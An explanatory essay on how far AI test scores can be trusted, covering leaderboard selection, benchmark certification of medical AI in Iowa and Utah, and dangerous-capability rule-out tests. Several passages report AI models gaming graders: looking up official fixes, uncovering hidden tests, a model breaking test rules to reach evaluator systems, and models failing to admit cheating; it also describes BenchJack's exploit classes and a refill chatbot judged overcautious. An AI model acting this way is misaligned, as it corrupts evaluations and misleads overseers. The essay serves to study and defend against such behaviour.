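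Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed two million of these contests. They found that LMArena let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the one they chose. Meta had 27 private versions on the site in a single month before it released Llama 4. In a simulation, picking the best of ten versions added about 100 points to the expected top score. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, and they disclose this. (Koyejo is a co-author of this paper as well.)

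LMArena replied in 2025 that private testing helps developers find the version people like best, and that the leaderboard shows only the released model's score. It also rejected the simulation, likening it to arguing that basketball's best shooter must owe his record to an unfair system because he shoots better than the average player.

By a rough calculation, a score based on 3,000 votes has a standard error of about 6 points. If ten versions were equally popular, the top scorer would score about 10 points too high by luck, and the top scorer of 27 about 13. LMArena is right that most of a 100-point gain would not be luck, since a gain that large requires versions that really differ in popularity. But the ranking still compares one company's best of 27 versions with another company's only entry.

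Developers can also train a model to be popular with Arena voters. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related automatic test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. They estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from the site, while 41 fully open-source models had received 8.9% combined.

A simpler problem for certification, which Singh and colleagues point out, is that the version on the leaderboard may not be the one customers can use. They recommend that LMArena permanently publish every score, including those from private tests, and limit each company to a small number of private versions, such as three at a time.

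### Systems that exploit the grader

AI agents can look for weaknesses in a test themselves. The developer of the coding model IQuest-Coder-V1 claimed it scored 81.4% on SWE-bench. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model found about a quarter of its correct answers by looking up the official fixes in the projects' records. If those answers count as failures, the score falls to about 61%.

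Wang and colleagues built BenchJack, a program that directs a coding agent to study a benchmark's software, list its weaknesses and write an exploit that scores as high as possible without doing the tasks. The exploit may use only information and actions that would be available to a model during a normal run. On nine of ten popular benchmarks, BenchJack's exploits earned nearly perfect scores without solving a single task. On the tenth, AgentBench, the exploit worked on less than 90% of the tasks.

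BenchJack found 219 flaws, which Wang and colleagues sort into eight classes. Some benchmarks let the agent work in the same environment as the grader, so the agent can interfere with the marking. Others leave the reference answers where the agent can read them, or have a grader that runs the agent's code or relies on reports the agent can alter. The remaining classes are AI graders that the agent's answer can be written to persuade, matching rules that accept answers that only superficially resemble the correct one, gaps in the scoring logic, and permissions the task doesn't require. One flaw shared by every task in a benchmark could produce a perfect score, while dozens of flaws that each affected a single task barely changed the score.

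These results show how high a score can go without the skill, but not how often ordinary models cheat, because BenchJack was designed to find exploits. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has looked for cheating in its own cybersecurity tests, in which a model has to break into a simulated system within stated rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it examined for such behaviour sometimes tried to break the rules. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the number of models as five and the rate of such attempts by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as 14.1%.

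The rates are minimums, since AISI counted the attempts with an AI monitor that may have missed some. More capable models did not clearly cheat more often, which AISI attributes to differences in training. In one case, a mistake in the set-up made the task impossible. The model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's test systems, which set off a security alert.

### How to count a run in which the system cheated

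Suppose the insurer's system settles 140 of the 200 test claims correctly and 30 incorrectly, and finds the answer key for the other 30. The insurer can count those 30 runs in three ways:

| Treatment of the 30 runs | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 140 of 200 | 70% |
| Discard them | 140 of 170 | 82% |
| Count them as successes | 170 of 200 | 85% |

With a pass mark of 80%, whether the system passes depends on how evaluators score the runs in which it used the answer key. Without the key, it would have scored between 70%, if it had failed all of those claims, and 85%, if it had passed them all. Discarding the runs gives 82%, which assumes that the system would have done as well on those claims as on the others. If it looked for the key mainly when it was stuck, 82% is too high.

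METR (2026) found this problem on a much larger scale when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model METR had run in its standard harness. Among other things, it tried to uncover a task's hidden tests and extracted source code that described the expected answer. Under METR's usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, the model's 50% time horizon was about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting cheating as success raised the estimate to more than 270 hours. Discarding the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, but left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, and the confidence interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours.

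METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals by relying instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied. OpenAI had the right to review METR's report before publication, but METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result. METR believes the wording of the instructions can affect how often models cheat. Two testers could therefore get different scores from the same model because one stated the rules more clearly.

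Counting cheating as failure makes sense for the insurer, because live claims have no answer key. The resulting score is a cautious estimate of the system's skill. The 30 runs also give the insurer reason to ask what shortcuts the system would take at work.

### Why pressure gathers at the pass mark

According to Goodhart's law, a measure tends to become less reliable once people compete on it. Every extra point on a leaderboard is worth something, but when a contract or licence depends on a pass mark, most of the value lies in a few points around the mark.

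On the insurer's 200-claim test, raising a system's expected score from 79.5% to 80.5% increases its chance of passing by about 14 percentage points. Raising it from 70% to 71% adds about 0.2 points, and from 90% to 91% almost nothing. A developer whose system is just below the pass mark therefore has the most to gain from another private attempt or a little more practice on the format. A small boost is also most likely to produce a false pass for such a system.

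Teachers in New York used to mark the state's Regents examinations in their own schools. In *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, Thomas Dee and colleagues found far too many scores just above the pass mark and too few just below it. They estimated that teachers had raised about 40% of the scores near the mark. A tester with results from many AI systems could look for the same pattern, but most AI tests include too few systems to reveal it.

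### What the remedies can fix

The oldest remedy is to withhold the answers. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems recounts that statisticians recommended locking test data in a vault, but machine-learning researchers put it on the internet for everyone to use. A hidden test makes memorisation much harder, but developers can still train a system for that type of test, and a developer who can submit many times can learn about the hidden answers from the scores alone.

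Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt described a striking form of this attack in *The Ladder* (2015). Suppose the insurer's test asks only whether a policy covers each of 200 claims. A developer submits random guesses and sees the score. If it is below 50%, the developer reverses every guess. Each set of guesses is then right slightly more than half the time, about 52.8% on average. The developer takes a majority vote over $k$ such sets on a test of $n$ items, and the expected score is about

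$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{2k}{\pi n}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. After 250 submissions this is 81%, enough to pass, although the developer has never read a claim. Blum and Hardt's remedy is to report a new score only when it beats the developer's previous best by a clear margin. An insurer that certifies a single product can simply allow one submission.

Fresh items protect against memorisation even when the old ones are public. But Chatbot Arena receives new questions every day, and its rankings were still open to selection and to training on its data. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that models can become fitted to the formats and subjects popular there. New items may also differ in difficulty from the old ones, as the new ImageNet images did, so the tester has to set the pass mark again.

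Reading a run's transcripts can reveal that a system exploited the grader. AISI reviews them by hand for all the capability results it publishes and knows of no model that has cheated without being caught, though it accepts that this is no guarantee. Asking the models is unreliable, because they often failed to admit their attempts to cheat and described them as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. Reviewing transcripts also takes time that testers may not have before a release, and AISI expects it to become harder as models improve. Even if the review caught every case, testers would still face METR's problem of how to score those runs.

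Auditing a benchmark before publication avoids that problem if it removes the weakness before any system takes the test. Wang and colleagues offer a list of 30 yes-or-no questions for such audits. They also had a coding agent repair the benchmarks and ran BenchJack again. The repairs stopped nearly all the original exploits, but BenchJack found new ones. The share of exploitable tasks fell by more than half on only four of the ten benchmarks. Three rounds of repair brought the share below 10% on those four, and to zero on OSWorld and WebArena. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench were still highly exploitable after one round. Wang and colleagues conclude that a benchmark needs a new design if its agent and grader share an environment. A result of zero means that BenchJack found no more exploits, but a more capable agent might find some.

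Auditing the software does not affect which version a developer submits. To account for that choice, the tester needs a record of every attempt and a retest of the chosen version on new items.

Critics disagree about whether benchmarks are worth repairing. Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (2026) argues that oversight built on benchmarks misses how models "perform for the test" and should proceed by inquiry instead. In Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), Hardt says benchmarks are fundamentally broken but can be fixed, and that they have driven progress despite their faults. His work on equal practice supports his view, at least for comparing models.

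## Test scores as evidence that a system is fit for a job

Regulators sometimes have to decide whether an AI system may start work before anyone has seen it do the job for long. Two American medical cases show how much a test result can contribute to that decision. In 2018 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised an eye-screening system after a trial designed to test it on that specific task. Utah has since let a company's chatbot handle prescription renewals based on evidence from a different task, with doctors checking its decisions.

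### A screening system with targets fixed in advance

Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, can cause blindness. Treatment works best early, but fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as doctors recommend.

IDx-DR was the first AI system the FDA authorised to diagnose without a clinician also interpreting the image. Staff at a family doctor's practice take two photographs of each eye. The system then reports that it has detected more than mild retinopathy, that it hasn't, or that the pictures aren't good enough. The authorisation covers people aged 22 or older who have diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy.

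Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) describe the study behind the decision in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*. They enrolled 900 such people at ten primary care practices and fully analysed results from 819. The practices' own staff, who had never photographed an eye before, ran the system after four hours of training. Certified photographers then took wider, stereoscopic pictures of the same eyes. Three expert readers at a centre in Wisconsin graded these pictures by majority vote without seeing the system's results.

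The trial had separate limits for the two kinds of error. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the system detects, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the system clears.

| | Result | 95% confidence interval | Rate the trial had to rule out | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% | 75% | 85% |
| Specificity | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% | 77.5% | 82.5% |

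The estimated sensitivity was 87.2%, above the 85% that Abràmoff and colleagues emphasise. But its interval includes 85%, so the result would be undecided at that threshold under Epstein's three-verdict rule. The formal statistical test used a lower threshold of 75%, and the whole interval is above that. With the same estimate, the trial would have needed about 1,000 people with retinopathy, rather than 198, to put the whole interval above 85%.

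The conclusion also holds under a harsh assumption about missing data. The Wisconsin readers couldn't complete a grading for 40 people. If the system had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%, with an interval from 76.7% to 84.2%. The system couldn't read the photographs of another 33 people, ten of whom had the disease. This failure is less dangerous than a false all-clear, because the practice knows about it at once and can send the patient to a specialist.

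### Why the eye test's pass mark was informative

A single accuracy score would have been nearly useless here. A program that labeled all 819 people healthy would have been right 76% of the time, with perfect specificity and zero sensitivity. Setting separate minimums for sensitivity and specificity prevents good results on healthy people from making up for missed disease.

IDx paid for the trial, and Abràmoff had founded the company, so it mattered that the company was kept away from the results. An outside firm locked the system before the first patient and held its outputs until the data were final. Nobody analysed the results midway, so the company could not tune the system to the trial's patients or stop the trial when the figures looked good.

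The choice of patients and reference standard made the biggest visible difference. An almost identical version of the system had a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory dataset, about ten points higher than in the trial. Abràmoff and colleagues give several likely reasons. In the laboratory, the experts graded the same pictures that the system saw, so neither could notice disease that those pictures didn't show. In the trial, the Wisconsin readers had better pictures than the system, covering more than twice the area. Experienced photographers took the readers' pictures, while novices took the system's. A buyer who saw only the laboratory figure would have expected the system to miss 3% of cases, but it probably missed around 13%.

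The narrow task also limits what the result means. An all-clear for diabetic retinopathy doesn't mean that the eyes are healthy. The system failed to flag six people with a sign that can indicate glaucoma and 13 with possible signs of macular degeneration, but it wasn't designed to detect either disease. Most of the retinopathy cases it missed were milder, and it caught 37 of the 38 people whose sight was threatened by retinopathy.

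Besides the trial, the FDA required the company to submit a hazard analysis and the software's requirements and design, according to the agency's *De Novo Summary (DEN180001)*.

The system, now called LumineticsCore, has since spread. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* reports the manufacturer's figure of more than 1,000 clinics and says the company accepts liability by contract. According to *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*, autonomous AI screening raised the eye-screening completion rate among young people with diabetes to 100% in a randomised trial. This is good evidence that such systems reach patients, but not that they diagnose accurately in everyday use. Accuracy is hard to monitor because patients who get an all-clear rarely have the expert examination that would reveal a mistake.

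When the manufacturer paired an improved version with a cheaper handheld camera, it ran a new study at eight practices in 2023, which *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes. The camera takes one picture per eye with less contrast, so the old score no longer applied. (The researchers call the study preregistered, but they registered it on 29 March, almost four weeks after enrolment began.)

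### A chatbot that renews prescriptions

Doctronic runs a chatbot that discusses many kinds of health problems and can connect users to a doctor by video. In October 2025 the company signed a 12-month agreement with Utah covering a much narrower job. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows the company's system to renew existing prescriptions for a fixed list of about 190 drugs, but not to start or change a treatment or renew a controlled substance.

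A patient proves their identity, photographs the label on their medicine and answers questions about side effects, other drugs and recent illness. An AI system then approves the prescription renewal or passes the case to a doctor. State and federal law don't ordinarily allow this, but Utah waived its own rules and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, as the Associated Press reported in *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

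Doctronic supported its application with a study, written partly by its founders, of 500 urgent-care consultations. The system's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases, and its leading diagnosis matched in 81%. Utah officials said the study helped inform their decision, according to Medical Economics (2026).

The 99.2% figure has little sampling error (the interval runs from about 98% to 99.7%), but it comes from urgent care, which is a different task from renewing prescriptions. Urgent-care patients arrive with a new complaint, while renewing a prescription requires noticing when a long-standing treatment no longer suits the patient. The plans also agreed far more often than the diagnoses did, so many of the cases may have called for much the same treatment whatever the cause, which would make it easy to produce a matching plan.

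Utah did not treat the score as a certificate. The agreement says it is neither an endorsement nor an approval, and it makes the system earn its independence in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every decision, before the pharmacy receives the renewal |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

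The agreement names measures for each phase, such as how often doctors agree with the system, but sets no pass marks. Accounts of the phases also differ. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* describes a review of the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* says the company will check 10% of cases in phase two. The state can amend the protocol in writing, so the rules may have changed. Checking 10% of the 1,000 patients' renewals would provide about a tenth of the evidence that the signed version would have provided.

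### What the pilot has found so far

Fierce Healthcare also reports results from the first five months, all in phase one. The system recommended renewing 72 out of every 100 requests. Doctronic's own doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. They agreed with 69% of the system's refusals and considered the others overly cautious. Per 100 requests, that makes six or seven renewals that the first doctor wouldn't yet approve and about nine needless referrals. Those renewals could harm a patient, while a needless referral mostly wastes time.

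A higher figure, 97%, counts the cases in which at least one of two doctors approved the renewal. The second doctor looked at a case only when the first wanted more information before approving it, so the second review could only raise the figure. If two doctors each approved 91% of renewals at random, at least one would approve 99.2%. A more useful comparison, in slides from the State of Utah, is that doctors agree with the system about as often as they agree with each other. Some of the disagreement may therefore be ordinary inconsistency among experts, as it was among the maintainers who reviewed code for METR.

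The doctors judged each renewal from the information the system had gathered, so they wouldn't know about a symptom it had failed to ask about. The laboratory experts who graded IDx-DR's own pictures were in the same position, and the 97% sensitivity in that study fell by about ten points when other experts had better pictures. Utah could test for a similar drop by having doctors interview a sample of patients before seeing the system's notes.

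Doctronic co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals after findings that it was overcautious. That might well improve the system, but the reviews so far would then describe an earlier version, and looser settings could replace some needless referrals with harmful renewals.

About three months into the pilot, the state's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the risk in each disagreement as minor to moderate. Outside testers found weaknesses that a hostile user might exploit, although the state thought its safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The state has since begun an independent evaluation.

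Eleven of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter in April 2026 asking the state to suspend the pilot, which they had learned of only after the agreement was made. The state refused, saying that a doctor still approved every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). The American College of Physicians objected that agreement rates alone don't show that the system is safe to use independently. It added that a refill request can be a chance to notice a worsening illness.

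The state has a good case for continuing phase one, since a doctor can stop any bad renewal that the notes reveal. The College objects to the later phases, and it has the better argument there because nobody has yet tested how well the system gathers information. Utah has meanwhile widened the experiment, and by October 2026 it also had pilots with Legion, Nolla and August AI (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*).

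### How much use it takes to show safety

Utah's later phases depend on experience to supply evidence that the original test didn't. How much experience this takes depends on how rare the worst failures are. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND worked out an extreme case in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American roads saw about 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven. By the rule for flawless trials, self-driving cars would need to cover

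$$\frac{3}{1.09/100{,}000{,}000} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

without a single death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years.

Even a fleet whose true death rate was half the human rate would probably fail this test, because it would have only a 22% chance of covering the distance without a death. If the fleet's death rate equaled the human rate, estimating it to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles.

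Less serious events are more common, so evidence about them builds up faster:

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed without one |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million |

A developer can drive a few million miles before a wide release, but a low crash rate over those miles implies a low death rate only if the machine's crashes are about as deadly as people's. A car that never bumps into anything while parking might still fail to recognise a lorry across the road. The mild disagreements in Utah are similarly weak evidence about a rare renewal that could kill someone.

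Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't prove safety by test driving alone before release. They called for other methods of testing and for regulation that can adapt as evidence comes in. Releasing a system in stages is one such approach, and some arithmetic shows what it achieves. After $n$ uses without a serious failure, the same rule allows a failure rate of up to about $3/n$, so if the next stage is $k$ times as large as all the use so far, the expected number of serious failures in it is at most about

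$$kn \times \frac{3}{n} = 3k.$$

A stage that doubles total use therefore risks about three serious failures, however large $n$ already is. If Utah's phases one and two went perfectly for 1,250 patients and the state then opened phase three to 100,000, that stage would be 80 times as large as everything before it and would risk about 240 serious failures. Small stages limit how much harm a system can do before anyone finds out, though they don't make the system safer.

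This works only if someone notices the failures. If monitoring detects a share $d$ of them, the bound weakens to $3/(dn)$. Suppose Utah's system handled 10,000 renewals a month in phase three and doctors reviewed 5% of them. A month in which the doctors found nothing wrong would still be compatible with about 60 serious errors. Patients' complaints and pharmacists' questions would catch some of these, but a pharmacist can't see that the chatbot didn't ask about chest pain.

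The evidence also has to carry over from one stage to the next. A car's safe driving in dry Phoenix is little evidence that it can handle snow, and an update may introduce new failures. The tester has to restart at least part of the count after either change. Koyejo suggests that regulators who lack good evidence beforehand should keep deployment controlled and reversible. Utah can end its agreement with Doctronic at any time and for any reason, although that won't undo harm to patients who have already taken the wrong drug.

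### What buyers and regulators ask for

Companies choosing AI products can also try a system before committing to it. The practitioners Hardy and colleagues interviewed didn't consider a high benchmark score enough on its own. According to Koyejo's account of the interviews, people in product and policy work complained that benchmarks had poorly defined goals and didn't reflect real use, although academics found public benchmarks suitable for tracking research progress.

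Hardy and colleagues recommend that benchmark developers involve experts in the field and show the trade-offs between different aspects of performance, rather than reduce them to one score. The IDx-DR trial did this by setting separate limits for missed disease and needless referrals. An insurer could likewise set one limit for wrongful payments and another for wrongful refusals.

Official guidance generally asks for evidence tied to the intended use. NIST's voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) tells organisations to demonstrate performance under conditions similar to deployment and to document how far the results generalise. NIST's draft *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) advises evaluators to define their objective before they choose a benchmark, quantify uncertainty and qualify the claims they make from the results. The European Union's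 AI Act will require developers to test high-risk systems against measures and thresholds that they have set beforehand and that suit the system's purpose.

None of these documents names a general benchmark score that clears a system for use, and no jurisdiction appears to accept one as sufficient. Koyejo notes that real certificates exist in narrow, regulated fields such as medical devices and aviation, but he thinks nobody yet knows how to build an equivalent for open-ended AI systems.

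Scores may still carry more weight informally than the rules suggest. Stanford HAI warns that people already make high-stakes decisions about regulation, funding and deployment based on questionable readings of benchmarks. Utah's use of the urgent-care study is a mild example, because the state added its own checks.

### When the alternative is no help at all

Supporters of early use argue that demanding a high standard of proof also harms people. If patients would otherwise get no care or use an untested system, a tested system with known faults may be the better choice. The eye-screening figures support this argument well. Abràmoff and colleagues cite studies in which ophthalmologists examining patients' eyes detected only 33%, 34% or 73% of the cases that expert readers found in photographs.

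Take 1,000 people with diabetes, 200 of whom have more than mild retinopathy. If half of them see an eye doctor and the doctor detects 73% of cases, 73 people learn that they have the disease. If all 1,000 are screened by IDx-DR during a visit to their family doctor, the system reads about 96% of the photographs and detects 87% of the cases it can read, so about 168 people learn of it. In general, a system that reaches a share $r$ of patients and detects a share $s$ of cases finds more disease than doctors who reach a share $c$ and detect a share $h$ whenever

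$$rs > ch.$$

The screening would also refer about 70 people without the disease to eye doctors, who may already be scarce. The extra diagnoses prevent blindness only if the people diagnosed, many of whom had been missing their eye examinations, go to the specialist this time.

For prescription renewals, the argument is plausible but much less well supported. Doctronic says in its proposal that all but five of Utah's counties are short of primary care doctors in at least some areas, and that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If that is the usual practice, a chatbot that asks about side effects and drug interactions could be more careful than what it replaces. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) makes a similar comparison when it considers whether the system needs patients' full medical records, weighing the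 benefits of those records against the information clinicians ordinarily have when they renew a prescription.

The chatbot should be compared with ordinary practice, but nobody has yet measured the difference for patients. The state says it has no robust evidence of benefit so far, because it scheduled most of those measurements for later phases. Some patients who use the chatbot might otherwise have gone without their medicine, while others might have seen a doctor who would have noticed a problem. A regulator also cannot assume that some help is always better than none, since people with a chatbot in the Oxford trial identified their condition no more often than people without one.

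A randomised comparison could settle much of this for renewals. Utah could offer the system to some eligible patients immediately and to others six months later, then count missed doses, hospital visits and late diagnoses in each group.

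## Test scores as evidence that a model is not dangerous

The IDx-DR trial and Utah's pilot both tested whether a system was good enough for a job. AI developers also test their most capable models for the opposite reason, to find out whether a model is too weak to help someone build a weapon or break into a company's network. In these rule-out tests, a low score counts as evidence that the model lacks a dangerous ability.

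Developers use these tests to apply their safety policies. The policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a developer must add stricter safeguards. In 2025, Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 4 could help people with biological weapons, using trials with volunteers, expert testers and sets of virology problems. According to Anthropic's *System card* (2025), the company could not rule out a worrying amount of help, so it released the model under stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, without having to show that the model was dangerous.

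### Why only a low score is reassuring

A low score is evidence that a model can't cause a particular harm if that harm requires the skill being tested. A model that can't find a flaw in a small practice program is unlikely to find one in a bank's servers. A model that finds the practice flaw may also be able to find one in the servers, so its success doesn't rule out danger. Success doesn't show that the model is dangerous either, since most serious harms also require other skills, equipment and people, as the laboratory trial with novices suggested.

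Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model has a dangerous ability. Let $s$ be the probability that a model with the ability passes the test, and $f$ the probability that a model without it passes. The result changes the odds as follows:

$$\text{after a fail: odds} \times \frac{1-s}{1-f}, \qquad \text{after a pass: odds} \times \frac{s}{f}.$$

If 95% of dangerous models and 60% of harmless ones pass a test, failing it lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 20% to 3%. Passing raises that chance only to 28%, because many harmless models pass too.

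A fail is reassuring only if the tester made a serious attempt to bring the skill out. If the tester allows too little time or uses a poor harness, so that $s$ drops to 60% and $f$ to 38%, a fail lowers the chance of danger only to 14%. Refusals also weaken the evidence, because a model that declines a task looks like one that can't do it. One remedy is to test a variant with reduced safety training, as Anthropic did when measuring how well Claude Opus 5.5 could run a covert influence campaign (*System Card*, 2026).

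The two kinds of error also change places:

| | The model passes | The model fails |
|---|---|---|
| It has the dangerous ability | The developer adds safeguards that it needs | False fail: the developer releases a dangerous model without them |
| It lacks the ability | False pass: the developer adds safeguards that it doesn't need | The developer rightly releases it without them |

When a test is used to show that a model is not dangerous, the most harmful error is a false fail, in which the test misses a dangerous ability that the model has. The cautious choice is therefore to score generously, whereas an insurer would score strictly because it worries most about a false pass that puts an incompetent system to work. A tester can give credit for finished parts of a task, take the best of several attempts, and count successes that the model reached by a shortcut. For instance, METR made several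 estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, and the one that counted cheating as success would be the safest to use when ruling out dangerous abilities.

The rule for confidence intervals reverses as well: to rule out danger, the tester wants the whole interval below the mark.

### A simulated attack on a company network

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) sets models puzzles that each test a single hacking skill. Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model announced in April 2026, solved 73% of the expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. Real attacks require an intruder to chain dozens of such steps together. AISI tests this with a simulation it built, The Last Ones, in which a model attacks a company network in 32 steps, from scouting it to taking it over. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* estimates that a person would need 20 hours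 to complete the simulation.

AISI repeated the exercise in May with a newer version of Mythos Preview and with OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

| Model | Attempts finished | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 28% |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |

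A single finished attempt refutes the claim that Mythos Preview can't take over a network like this one. Ten attempts are too few to show how often it would succeed, but an attacker who can keep trying may not care. Even at a success rate of 11%, an attacker who made ten independent tries would succeed at least once about two-thirds of the time, if nobody noticed the failures.

Opus 4.6 failed to finish in all ten attempts, but that result is compatible with a success rate of up to 28%. It also doesn't establish that Opus 4.6 was worse than the first Mythos Preview, which finished three of its ten attempts. If the two models were equally good and finished three of the 20 attempts between them, there would be about a one in ten chance that all three successes were Mythos Preview's.

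Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, and Opus 4.6 completed 16. Mythos Preview's three finished attempts account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, so its other seven averaged about 18, not far above Opus 4.6. Most of its lead came from the attempts it finished. Opus 4.6's average is still a useful warning, because a skilled attacker could take over where the model got stuck. It doesn't mean that the model did half the work, since the later steps may be much harder.

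AISI's network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems once someone has given it access. These easy conditions are useful in a test meant to rule out danger, because a model that fails against an undefended network will probably fail against a defended one. The token limit makes such a test less reliable. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes), and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit, so a model that fails within it might succeed with more tokens.

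Another AISI simulation, Cooling Tower, represents an attack on industrial equipment. Mythos Preview failed it in April, but AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at such attacks, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. A month later, the newer version finished the simulation in three of ten attempts, so anyone who had taken the April failure as proof that Mythos Preview lacked this ability would have had to withdraw that conclusion.

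### Claude Opus 5.5 and novel weapons

Anthropic's safety policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers help making known weapons, and CB-2 covers help making novel ones. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, it treated the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

Anthropic had set the CB-2 threshold in advance, but as a description rather than a score. *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' documents, compares two versions of the wording. The older version covered assistance to expert-backed teams with moderate resources. The newer one requires a model to be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but on a plain reading it raises the threshold, because a model could help such a team a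 great deal without being able to replace a leading specialist.

Test scores support only part of the finding. Across its tests, Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1 and hadn't improved on several weaknesses the company had considered disqualifying in that model. Anthropic judges that these weaknesses limit how far Opus 5.5 can replace scarce human expertise.

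This argument can in principle rule out that a model has reached CB-2, because a model that lacks a necessary skill stays below the threshold however well it does elsewhere. But Anthropic's experts have to be right that the skill is necessary, and a determined user must not be able to overcome the weakness. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) in *Claude Opus 5*, Anthropic considered the earlier Opus 5 weaker in biology partly because it checked its own work unproductively and misjudged how large a task should be. Users might be able to fix habits like these with better instructions.

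The comparison with Mythos 5.1 adds less evidence that Opus 5.5 is not dangerous. A comparison is most convincing when the new model is clearly weaker than one the developer has already cleared. Anthropic could make that case in June for Claude Sonnet 5, which its *System Card* (2026) says didn't advance the company's capability frontier. Opus 5.5 matches or beats Mythos 5.1 on many tests, so Anthropic can't make the same argument for it. Small increases can also add up over repeated comparisons. If each model may score three points above the last and still count as similar, the fifth successor could be 15 points above the model that experts first examined. Comparing every model with that first one would prevent this.

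Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names two of the outside testers that examined the model before release, Frontier Design and METR. METR (2026) had access to the model for ten business days and used five tasks to study whether it would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. METR did not set out to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it. METR's work is therefore not evidence about weapons, and Anthropic cites external testing only to support its finding on AI research.

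The published evidence supports the claim that Opus 5.5 shares some weaknesses with Mythos 5.1, but the claim that Opus 5.5 is below CB-2 rests mainly on the judgment of Anthropic's experts. A mistake about this would matter less than usual because Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 the same expanded biological safeguards as its Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 models.

### GPT-6 Astra and cyberattacks

OpenAI's cybersecurity thresholds are High and Critical. A model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws (zero-days) of all severity levels in many well-protected real systems without human intervention. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on such systems given only a general goal.

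On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for Astra, then still in development. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company based this judgement on preliminary tests and expert assessments. The company paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring the model for risky actions in training and testing. A rule-out policy calls for this response because waiting for proof would have left the model less protected.

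On 1 September OpenAI went further and concluded that Astra had reached Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the training data might have included answers, so it built a new version of the test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. On that version, Astra gained control much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

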